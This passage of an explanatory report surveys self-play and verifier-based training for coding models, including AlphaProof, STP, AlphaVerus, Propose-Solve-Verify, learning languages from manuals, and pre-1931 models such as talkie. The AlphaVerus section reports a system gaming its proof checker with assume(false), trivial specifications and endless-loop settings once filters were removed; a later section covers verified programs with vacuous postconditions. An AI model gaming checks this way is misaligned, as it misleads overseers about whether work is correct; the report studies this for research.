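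Starting with 101 real software issues, SWE-growth raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. Liang and colleagues' own version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 29.1% without a teacher and 29.9% with one, and imitating a teacher on more than 6,500 examples gave 30.8%. On a test of general command-line work, imitation lowered the student's score from 11.0% to 9.8%, while SWE-growth raised it to 17.2%. SWE-bench Pro scores varied by a little over a percentage point between evaluations, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain.

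The student could also learn from a teacher that was no better than itself. In one experiment, a smaller teacher solved 192 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and the student solved 199. After learning from that teacher, the student improved and solved 25 tasks that neither had solved before. Some of those would be luck, since chance affects every attempt. In another experiment, the student solved 65 new tasks after training but failed 44 that it had previously solved.

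This matters for a learner trained only on textbooks, which would have no stronger model to imitate. It could imitate the worked examples in its books instead when learning to write short programs. Such examples could teach it to handle large projects only if a book went through repairs to one in detail, and few do.

### How long the gains continue

In AlphaGo Zero's case, self-play was still bringing improvement after 40 days. The programming systems have levelled off after a few rounds. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, compared several of them with the same 9-billion-parameter model and the same budget of 12,000 problems per round. Their own method, Socratic-SWE, turns records of the model's past attempts into short notes on its recurring mistakes and successful habits, then uses the notes to generate problems that target the weaknesses. The model solved 42.6% of SWE-bench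 Verified at the start. The table gives the change in percentage points from that figure:

| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero (rewards agreement among answers) | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Absolute Zero | +1.6 | +2.4 | +1.8 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | +1.6 | +3.2 | +4.4 |
| Socratic-SWE | +3.6 | +5.8 | +7.8 |

Each point is only five problems, so Absolute Zero's gain is hard to distinguish from measurement error, and R-Zero probably had no effect. Xiao and colleagues had to adapt the rival methods themselves, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. Self-play SWE-RL gained much less here than in Meta's own experiment, which used a larger model and 512 graphics processors. Still, methods that practised on real projects did better than the one built around short programs.

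When the researchers continued to a fifth round, Self-play SWE-RL reached 48% and Socratic-SWE 52%, and both had almost stopped improving. They attribute this to the fixed set of projects, which eventually yields few new weaknesses to work on. Liang and colleagues tested larger starting sets by running SWE-growth with 101, 400 and 1,000 real issues. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%, so about ten times as many real issues added 1.3 points. On the command-line test the scores were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%, with no sign of a benefit.

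## Self-play with a proof checker, 2024 to 2026

A formal specification is the closest thing in programming to the rules of Go. The rules determine the winner of every possible game, and a proof checker likewise accepts a program only if it meets its specification on every permitted input.

Sorting shows how proof checking differs from unit testing. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives three unit tests for a sorting function. `[1, 2, 3]` and the empty list should come back unchanged, and `[3, 2, 2, 1]` should become `[1, 2, 2, 3]`. A program that reverses any list whose first number is larger than its last, and leaves all other lists alone, passes all three tests but incorrectly turns `[2, 3, 1]` into `[1, 3, 2]`.

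A specification has a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. For sorting, the postcondition might say that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. The reversing program fails this, since nobody can prove something that is false for `[2, 3, 1]`. However, a program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Each tightening of the postcondition rules out one useless program and may let in another:

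| Postcondition | A program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always return an empty list |
| The output is also as long as the input | Return the right number of zeros |
| Every number in the output also appears in the input | Repeat the first number, so `[3, 1, 2]` gives `[3, 3, 3]` |
| The output has each number exactly as often as the input does | Only a program that really sorts |

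### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if every program it accepts meets the specification. The checker that accepts the empty-list program is sound, but the specification is incomplete because it allows wrong outputs. *DafnyCert* (2026) gives a way to expose this problem. A specification is weak if two programs both satisfy it but return different outputs for the same valid input, as the empty-list program and a real sorting program do under the first postcondition. A weak specification is not always a mistake, since a request for any route through a maze has many right answers. Papers also use these terms differently. *VerusEval* (2026) calls a specification "sound" if it rules out every wrong output and "complete" if it allows every correct one.

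Checkers have their own completeness problem, because they reject some correct programs. Wilf and colleagues trace this to a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice, which implies that no general method of analysing programs can be both sound and complete. Programmers therefore give the checker hints. For a function that loops through a list to find its largest number, the programmer adds a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. Here the invariant is that the current maximum is at least as large as every number so far and equal to one of them. The checker confirms that each pass preserves the invariant, which at the end of the list is the same as the postcondition.

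Writing such hints is a separate skill, and it makes verified programming much harder than ordinary programming. It also affects training, because a sound checker may reject a correct program that only lacks a hint. The programs it accepts are still safe examples to learn from.

### AlphaProof: tree search in a proof language

DeepMind's AlphaProof, the most direct descendant of AlphaZero, writes proofs of mathematical theorems in the language Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

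A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean displays what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. To show that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes that P and Q are both true. A second splits the goal into two smaller goals, Q and P, each of which follows from the assumption. An unfinished proof therefore has a definite state, and a program can search ahead tactic by tactic much as it would in Go.

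AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Like AlphaZero's, it suggests moves and estimates a value, which here reflects the number of steps still needed. Each tactic subtracts one point, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits, AlphaProof must prove every part, and the value depends on the longest branch. If the two parts need three and seven more steps, the value is −7 instead of −10. This encourages it to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

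Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematics, equivalent to 1.5 million textbooks. It then learned from 300,000 steps in human-written proofs from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Those steps contain only about 5 million tokens, or 25 textbooks, and Hubert and colleagues regard the pretraining as an essential foundation for learning from so little. During reinforcement learning, a tenth of the training examples came from Mathlib and the rest from AlphaProof's own proofs.

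AlphaProof needed a huge collection of statements to prove, because mathematics has no single starting point like Go's empty board, from which self-play can reach every other position. DeepMind collected about a million problems in ordinary language and trained a version of its Gemini model to translate them into Lean, starting with about 2,500 translations by experts. The model translated each problem many times, producing 80 million formal statements. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a single translation was right only 60% of the time.

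Wrong translations did little damage. The system chose at random whether each attempt would try to prove or disprove the statement, so a statement made false by a bad translation was still a good exercise. Mistranslations do more damage in programming. If someone mistranslates a request for a sorting function as "the output is in order", the solver learns that returning an empty list counts as success.

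AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took about 100,000. The system prioritized problems it solved only some of the time, and searched more on those it kept failing. For the hardest problems, it also practised during the test. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, such as simpler cases or possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof trained on them before trying the original again. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved 33.2% with two minutes of computing on one chip, 43.7% with 12 hours and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of this practice.

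At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, in two to three days each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AI systems have since moved far beyond competition mathematics, but AlphaProof is still the clearest demonstration that AlphaZero's method works with a proof checker in place of the rules of a game.

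### Provers that set their own theorems

AlphaProof practised on translated human problems, whereas the language model in *STP*, the Self-play Theorem Prover, wrote its own. Dong and Ma (2025) gave the model two roles, a conjecturer that proposes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. They trained the conjecturer on its earlier statements that the prover could only just prove, so the statements became harder as the prover improved. Theorems are convenient for a model to invent because the statement defines success and needs no tests.

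During its training in Lean, STP generated 51.3 billion tokens, about 256 shelves of textbooks. It proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection, while the best earlier method, which only practised on existing statements, had proved 13.1%. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, it proved 8 of 644 with 3,200 attempts at each. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) criticises STP for drifting towards a few topics even when it starts from varied statements.

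Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran this kind of training for much longer to see where it stalls. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on Lean. Their targets were 3,323 formal problems, most translated from human mathematics. For each problem the solver had not yet solved, a conjecturer wrote an easier, related one. The solver made eight attempts at every problem, including the new ones.

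A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored the invented problems. With s as the share of attempts that succeeded, the conjecturer's reward was

reward = (1 − s) × (relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance to the target is scored from 0 to 5 and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem includes an unnecessary assumption and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solver fails six of eight attempts at a problem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 4.5. The reward is 0 if the complexity is 3 or 4, if the solver never solves the problem, or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch.

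The Guide was meant to keep the conjecturer from inventing theorems that were hard but useless. Without it, the share of problems whose conclusions contained alternatives joined by "or" rose from under 10% to more than 80%, and conclusions grew to almost ten times their normal length. To address the same tendency, *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proposes having the conjecturer try to increase a measure of how varied its conjectures are.

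After 6.3 million generated answers, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model in the same family. The comparison favored the small model, which trained on those problems and generated about 1,900 answers for each, while the large model had four attempts at each. A comparison with the same small model trained only on the target problems shows more clearly what self-play added. Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that version never solved.

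The Guide contributed little to the final score. Bailey and colleagues extrapolated the learning curves and estimated that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the Guide and 65.5% without it, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Giving the conjecturer unsolved problems as targets mattered much more. Without targets or the Guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning, however many of the conjecturer's theorems it practised on. End-of-chapter textbook exercises could serve as targets in the same way, provided the learner could already solve some of the easier ones.

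Bailey and colleagues mention a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues in which an agent builds up mathematics from axioms alone. AlphaProof, STP and the self-guided prover, by contrast, all began with pretrained language models.

### AlphaVerus and the shortage of examples

Verus is a tool for proving that programs in Rust, a widely used programming language, meet their specifications. Models have very few examples of Verus code to learn from. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) counted fewer than ten public Verus repositories, although Rust has millions of code examples. They had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B translate 562 programs into Verus from Dafny, an older language built for verification.

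AlphaVerus generated many translations of each program. If none passed the checker, it repeatedly revised the promising failures, using the checker's error messages to decide which versions to work on next. Successful translations became examples in the prompt for the next round, so the system improved without any change to the model's parameters. It translated about 45% of the programs.

The checker could not verify that a translated specification still meant the same thing, so AlphaVerus used three filters. The first searched for commands that switch off checking. The second used a model to compare the translation with the original. In the third, a model generated trivial solutions, such as an empty array, and AlphaVerus discarded the translation if one of them satisfied the specification.

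The researchers then removed the filters to see what would happen. The system soon began using `assume(false)`, a debugging command that makes the checker accept any program. It reused its successes as examples, so one use of the command spread to nearly every translation. After the researchers banned the command, the system turned to trivial specifications and a setting that permits endless loops. The proof checker worked correctly throughout, but the model could still change what it had to prove.

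### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues used the AlphaVerus translations as the starting point for self-play. They had 274 seed specifications and a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, which had already learned ordinary programming. Each round has five steps:

1. **Solve.** The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool. An attempt includes both the program and the hints the checker needs.
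2. **Verify.** Verus accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. **Train.** A fresh copy of the original model learns by example from the accepted programs, with at most one for each specification. Rejected programs play no part, because some of them may be correct.
4. **Label.** The system labels each specification by how many of the ten attempts passed. Eight or more make it easy, two to seven medium, one hard and none impossible.
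5. **Propose.** A prompt shows the proposer 12 specifications with their labels, three of each kind, and asks for a new one at a chosen difficulty. The system requests equal numbers of all four kinds, removes duplicates and malformed specifications, and adds the rest to the pool.

Only the examples in the proposer's prompt change, and these come from a growing pool with up-to-date labels. The proposer is not trained, whereas Absolute Zero trained its proposer with a reward.

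The main experiment took about 24 hours on eight graphics processors. The table gives pass@1, counting an attempt as correct if the checker accepts it:

| Method | 274 seed specifications | 78 held-out MBPP problems | 85 held-out HumanEval functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus prompting, no training | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on solutions to the seeds only | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Propose, Solve, Verify | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |

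The 65.6% overstates the general gain, because the solver had practised on those same specifications, though never on human-written solutions to them. On MBPP, a fairer test, it solved about 20 of 78 problems, compared with five for prompting and nine for training on the seeds alone. That is well below phi-1's 55.5% on the ordinary version of MBPP, but phi-1 did not have to prove its programs correct.

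In a second set of experiments, Wilf and colleagues started the loop from the 78 MBPP specifications instead of the seeds, and pass@1 on MBPP reached 36.8%. Training only on solutions to those specifications, without the invented problems, gave 3.8%. This was worse than no training, presumably because the model solved so few of them that it had almost nothing to learn from.

To find out which parts of the loop mattered, they removed one at a time. The figures average pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 over the three sets of problems:

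| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% |
| Without difficulty labels | 40.9% |
| With the same examples in every prompt | 38.7% |
| Without checking solutions before training | 27.9% |

Checking solutions was by far the most important part, as it had been for the puzzle-writing models of 2022. The labels helped only a little and controlled difficulty only loosely. On average, the solver passed 55% of attempts at problems the proposer had meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

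With a budget of 1,000 new specifications, five rounds of 200 brought pass@1 on the seed set to 42.3%, compared with 21.0% for a single round. Increasing the number of specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the seed score from 59.5% to 74.3% and the held-out MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0%, but left HumanEval at about 14%. The practice problems all came from the same Dafny programs, and HumanEval may have been too different from them.

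People contributed the checker, the thresholds, the human programs behind the 274 seeds, and the web-scale text and code from which the Qwen model learned to program. The seeds are the easiest to replace, because a good textbook on program verification could plausibly contain a few hundred exercises, and the method does not need their solutions. Replacing the Qwen model is much harder, because a model that was only beginning to program would write few programs that pass the checker.

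The method also checks only that new specifications are well formed, not that they are worth meeting. If the proposer specifies only that "the output is in order", a program that always returns an empty list passes the checker and becomes a training example. The AlphaVerus filters had cleaned the original translations, but Wilf and colleagues describe no such test for specifications that the proposer invents.

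The same kind of loop can use other exact checkers. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model invented planning problems in words and turned them into equations, and standard optimisation software checked the answers.

### Verified programs that are still wrong

By late 2026, models could satisfy a proof checker on small programs almost every time, which made weak specifications the larger worry. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rebuild an existing system that writes programs in Dafny and then converts them to Python. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the checker had confirmed little more than that they would finish and avoid certain errors. The model had followed the system's example prompt, which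 also had no postcondition.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a postcondition written directly into the program can also be meaningful. Vempaty and colleagues' own system always includes such a reference, yet 11.5% of its verified programs in one set of Rust problems and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. They illustrate the cause with a specification for finding the largest number in a list that requires only a result of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` satisfies it.

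Most of the remedies bring back tests, but use them to check the specification instead of the program. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards a model for writing specifications that reject outputs known to be wrong. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), two models added specifications and hints to 110 Dafny programs. They succeeded on 98.2% within eight attempts, and the accompanying tests exposed weak postconditions even in programs that Dafny had accepted. A single test, that `[3, 1, 2]` should become `[1, 2, 3]`, is enough to reject the first three postconditions in the sorting table, since each also allows `[3, 3, 3]` or a worse output. Textbook exercises often come with sample outputs, which a learner could use to check its own specifications.

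### How much software has a formal specification

Very little real software has a formal specification. *CASP* (2025) reports a "pronounced scarcity" of public C code with specifications in the standard notation, and much of what exists fails verification. Some important programs have proofs, including the CompCert C compiler, which Hubert and colleagues mention as a product of extensive expert work. For scale, *Software is infrastructure* (2025) quotes a 2005 estimate by the software engineer Grady Booch that the world writes about 35 billion lines of code a year.

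Models can produce verified code in large quantities. *SpecRL* mentions a project that generated 6.9 million verified Rust programs, but these are synthetic, so a learner limited strictly to textbooks could not use them. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark closer to professional work, asks AI agents to build verified versions of 43 real projects with 2,705 specifications in total. Thirteen of the projects were already written in a verification language, the largest with about 57,000 lines. The other 30 came from ordinary Python projects that had no specifications, so *Vero* supplies them.

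The Django login repair described earlier suggests why specifications for large projects are so rare. The new rule takes one sentence, but to prove that Django follows it, someone would first have to formally describe how the database library behaves, along with every part of Django that the login code calls. A specification can settle whether a small function is right as firmly as the rules of Go settle who won a game, but most of the specifications a large project would need have not been written yet.

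## Learning a programming language from its manual, 2024 to 2026

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so translating it is a good test of whether a language model can learn from a book. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave several models parts of a linguist's grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 sentences with English translations. They then asked the models to translate new sentences from Kalamang to English and from English to Kalamang. The grammar, word list and translated sentences were in the prompt, the text a model receives along with the question, so the models could consult them but did not train on them.

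The researchers scored each translation by how many short runs of characters it shared with a correct one. An identical translation scores 100.

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who learned from the same materials | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the whole Kalamang grammar in its prompt, translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

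In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) then tested which part of the book had helped. They separated its translated example sentences from its explanations of the grammar and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, and a conventional translation program trained on example sentences did about as well as a large model given the grammar book. The explanations were more useful for questions about grammar itself, such as whether a sentence is well formed.

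The models translating Kalamang got little from most of the words in their grammar book, but exact rules should be more useful to a programmer. A translation with a wrong ending still gets most of its marks, while a program with a wrong bracket doesn't run. A programmer can also test a rule by running a line of code, whereas the models had no speaker to ask.

### Cangjie, a language too new for the training data

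Huawei released the programming language Cangjie in June 2024, and very little public code uses it. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three large models could learn Cangjie while solving problems, without further training. The main test was 155 HumanEval problems that the researchers had rewritten for Cangjie by hand.

Each model worked as an agent that could read the official documentation by browsing the table of contents, searching by meaning, or looking up a particular data type. It could also run any code, or submit a complete answer and learn whether it passed a few public tests. After at most 15 steps, its answer was graded on a separate set of hidden tests.

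| What the model could use | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2% | 7.7% | 45.2% |
| One search of the documentation | 40.0% | 46.5% | 59.4% |
| Up to five searches | 47.1% | 52.9% | 65.8% |
| All the tools, including running code | 63.2% | 73.5% | 81.9% |

Claude scored 45.2% with no help, so it had probably trained on some Cangjie already, and the other two models give a cleaner test. With documentation alone, they went from solving almost none of the problems to solving about half.

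Running code brought a further gain. When Shen and colleagues let Qwen3-Max keep its reading tools but not run or submit anything, its score fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, hardly better than with five searches. Not all of that 20-point difference came from knowledge of Cangjie, because the model can also learn from a failed submission that its method may be wrong, and then try again. Removing the search tool lowered the score just as much, since the model then often used up its 15 steps looking for the right page. In successful attempts, the models mostly read first and ran code later.

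The share of programs that compiled (passed the language's checks on grammar and types) separates knowledge of Cangjie from knowledge of programming. With no help, 14 of Qwen3-Max's 155 programs compiled and 12 were correct. With all the tools, 125 compiled and 114 were correct. About nine out of ten programs that compiled were correct in both cases, so Qwen3-Max already knew how to solve these problems and lacked only the knowledge of Cangjie to write the solutions. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so all three models had probably trained on Python solutions to the same problems and needed the documentation more for Cangjie's notation than for a new skill.

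Examples mattered here too. When given 32 Cangjie programs with one bug each, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 56% and Qwen3-Max 62.5% without opening the documentation, although neither could translate any of 165 Java programs into Cangjie unaided. The comparison is rough because repairing one bug is easier than writing a whole program, but a faulty program shows most of the syntax needed to correct it, much as the translated sentences did in the Kalamang grammar.

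### FORM, a language for particle physicists

Physicists use FORM, which dates from 1984, for algebra on expressions with millions or billions of terms, too large for ordinary mathematical software. Its conventions are hard to guess from knowing other languages. For example, it has no built-in command for differentiation, and a loop that keeps adding to an expression overwrites the earlier result unless a `.sort` command comes between the steps.

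In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) gave models of up to 756 billion parameters one attempt at each task in several sets. On 100 open-ended instructions, none of the models tested without documentation wrote a program that ran. Four of them also failed all 44 tasks from a FORM tutorial without documentation. Chargeishvili then put the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide, about two printed pages, before each instruction. The share of the 100 programs that ran rose to 65% for GLM-5.3, 55% for GLM-5.2 and 48% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from zero to 34%.

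Running is a low standard, though. Chargeishvili also used FORM to subtract each program's answer from the reference answer and check that the difference was zero. Here are the results with the guide on two other sets of tasks:

| Model | 664 exactly specified calculations, correct | Tutorial tasks, programs that ran | Tutorial tasks, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 67.8% | 54.5% | 19.5% |
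| GLM-5.2 | 75.5% | 31.8% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 62.3% | 25.0% | 14.6% |

The last column leaves out three tutorial tasks whose answers FORM could not compare. Two pages of syntax were enough when the instruction named every symbol and operation, but not for the tutorial's tasks, which depend on knowing how FORM programs are usually written. On the 100 open-ended instructions, no large model got more than 5.6% of the checkable answers right, but many of those instructions were so vague that a reasonable program could fail the check.

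Even without documentation, GLM-5.3 completed 47% of a set of 32 longer tasks, as judged by another model. FORM's own check confirmed that the three best models had each solved between seven and nine of the 22 tasks with a definite answer. Chargeishvili attributes these results to the tasks being self-contained and closer to ordinary symbolic programming. But models would not solve a third of such tasks in a language they had never seen, so the largest ones had almost certainly trained on some FORM, and the guide filled gaps in their knowledge.

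Chargeishvili also trained Qwen3-8B to write FORM without a guide. DeepSeek-V4 Flash wrote about 10,000 candidate programs for exactly specified calculations. The system ran each one in FORM, rejected any that failed or gave a trivial answer, and used GLM-5.2 to check that the rest followed their instructions, which left 2,465 examples. Chargeishvili added 1,050 open-ended tasks based on the reference manual and a tutorial, 43 programs taken directly from the tutorial, and 1,075 questions and answers about the language. Training took 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

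The resulting model got 97.7% of the 664 calculations right, and 83% of its programs for the open-ended instructions ran. Both sets of tasks came from the same kind of process as the training examples, which probably helped. The model solved 14.6% of the independent tutorial tasks, no better than the large models with the guide. A version trained only on exactly specified calculations wrote running programs for 29% of the open-ended instructions, so variety in the practice material mattered.

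After training, putting the syntax guide in the main model's prompt raised the share of its programs that ran only from 83% to 88%, because the model had already learned most of the guide's content by training on checked programs. The guide helped the narrowly trained version more, raising its share from 29% to 62%. A textbook-only learner could also use FORM as its checker, but it would need to write the 10,000 candidates itself, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash had learned to program from web-scale data.

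### Fortran by trial and error

Practice can also begin with almost no instruction. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small models in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran, which are scarce in public code. The Stack v2, an earlier edition of Hugging Face's code collection, has about 200 GB of Python but only about 2 GB of Fortran. At four bytes per token, the Fortran comes to about 500 million tokens, or two and a half shelves of textbooks.

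The method works for any language because it checks only what a program prints. Each task describes an input and the required output as plain text, such as a number to read and "True" or "False" to print, so the same verifier can check a Fortran program and a Lua one. Adding a language requires only a short file with instructions for installing and running it. The researchers took 5,369 programming contest problems, had the model attempt each one 32 times, and gave each attempt a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

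The hardest case was Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model writing Fortran. Before training, it passed the tests in 158 of about 172,000 attempts (0.09%). If all the problems had been equally hard, only about 3% of the groups of 32 attempts would have contained a success, and the model would have learned nothing from the rest.

The training rule gave those few successes extra weight by dividing the push from the basic reward rule by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. If 16 of 32 attempts succeed, each success gets a push of +1 and each failure −1. If only one succeeds, the average reward is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174, so the success gets +5.6 and each failure −0.18. Over the whole training run, 6.64% of the model's attempts succeeded, about 70 times the original rate.

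The researchers then tested the models on contest problems not used in training. The last column gives the score of a much larger model for comparison.

| Language | Qwen 3 4B before | After training | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11% | 23% | 25% |
| Julia | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| R | 10% | 15% | 13% |
| OCaml | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Fortran | 0% | 15% | 3% |

The researchers had another model classify the mistakes in OCaml programs written before and after practice. Syntax errors fell from 55% of programs to 35%, and misuse of built-in functions from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because they are easier to notice once a program is otherwise correct. Most of the improvement was in things a manual would cover.

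The model did get some instruction for Fortran and OCaml. The researchers showed OpenAI's o3 a collection of the model's faulty programs, asked for 10 to 20 sentences of advice, and put that advice in front of every training problem. The advice was in effect a very short manual on the model's mistakes, written by o3, which already knew the language. The researchers left it out of the final tests, so the model had learned to work without it.

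Training on a stronger model's answers worked less well. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 12% on the Fortran test, and Qwen 3 4B reached only 3% after training on 1,987 of Claude's answers. The researchers had limited the cost of those answers to keep the comparison fair, so training on more of them might have worked better.

A learner that succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts can therefore improve through reward alone, which is encouraging for learning from books. However, Qwen 3 4B already knew how to solve contest problems in more common languages, and the researchers assume that it had trained on all public code. It rarely succeeded because it wrote bad Fortran, which is easier to correct than not knowing how to program. Two smaller models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, did not improve on the same problems, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.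 Training on the easier MBPP problems improved Qwen 3 4B's Lua and Julia, which suggests that a weaker learner should begin with simple exercises, as a human student does.

### talkie, a model from before computers

The models in these experiments had all learned to program before they were given the new language. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one that had not. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Digital computers did not exist then, so its training text should not have described any programs.

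The researchers compared talkie and several smaller models of the same kind with "modern twins". Each twin has the same design as its counterpart and was trained with the same amount of computation, but on web text, which includes some code. Each model made 100 attempts at each HumanEval problem, with a few other Python functions in the prompt as examples.

The pre-1931 models did far worse than their twins on pass@100. Levine and colleagues charted the scores without giving exact percentages, but the chart's scale ends at 25%, so the twins cannot have been strong programmers either. Every correct answer from a pre-1931 model was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt. The scores rose slowly but steadily as the models got larger.

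The researchers' favourite success was a decoder for a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies a program and sometimes alters a character has a fair chance of making that change within 100 attempts, so one case is weak evidence.

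talkie had no textbook. It met Python only as a handful of examples in a prompt, with no explanation, no interpreter and no chance to learn from its mistakes. Its scores are best read as a lower limit for a learner with good general English and no knowledge of computing. Training it on a few hundred programming books and then letting it practise would come much closer to the textbook-only learner, but Levine and colleagues report no such experiment.

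The 1930 limit also may not have held strictly, since talkie can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that such knowledge can come from documents with the wrong date, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. They had filtered the collection for anachronisms and are working on better filters. A misdated article about computers could have passed the filters too. The correct programs talkie wrote are simple, which suggests that it learned little or nothing about Python from such text, but even a small leak complicates a test of this kind.

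Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with a similar model, TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, publishers' notices and web addresses from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text came from Harvard Library books scanned by Google. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and made about two and a half passes over the collection. They did not test it on programming, but its results give an idea of how much general ability books alone provide. It scored 43.3% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Talkie scored 55.8%, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller model trained on modern data, scored 77.4%. Part of the gap exists because old books are a poor source for modern science questions. The 54 billion tokens are 270 times as much text as a thousand programming textbooks, so a learner restricted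 to the textbooks would have to learn English from far less.

Text quality matters as well. Books from before 1931 reach a computer as scans, and the software that converts them to text makes many errors. In one experiment by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on such text achieved only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Recent programming books exist in digital form, which avoids most of this loss. Older ones would need care, because the number of spaces at the start of a line matters in Python, and scanning software often gets it wrong.

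Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. No release was publicly known by early December. GPT-3 had failed every HumanEval problem, so a model at that level would probably still program poorly without further training.

### Recordings of coding agents at work

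In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer known as ricdomolm gave talkie that further training, using 100,000 recordings of coding agents repairing software. Each recording was a long sequence of commands, file contents and edits. In five runs at 446 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the trained model solved an average of 20, or 4.5%. Its web-trained twin, after the same training, solved about 26, or 5.75%. The six-task difference is about as large as the variation between talkie's own runs, which solved from 16 to 23 tasks.

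Surprisingly, a model trained almost entirely on text from before 1931 learned to repair a few real Python projects, and a matching model trained on general web text did only slightly better. Both scores are very low by 2026 standards, however, and the comparison could differ for stronger models.

Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, removed the earlier stage. Chai's models started from random settings and trained in one pass over 1.76 million recorded agent sessions and no other text. The sessions held about 63 billion tokens, or 315 shelves of textbooks. Chai tested the models on 91 of the easier SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because several other small models had already solved them.

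| Parameters (excluding the vocabulary table) | Tasks solved, standard design | Tasks solved, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 0 | 3 |
| 341 million | 15 | 23 |
| 905 million | 25 | 34 |

One of the smallest model's three successes was in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. A function returned the original dictionary of attributes instead of a copy, so changing the result also changed the input. The fix was suggested in the bug report, but the model still had to find the right file, make the edit and check it, which took 25 tool calls.

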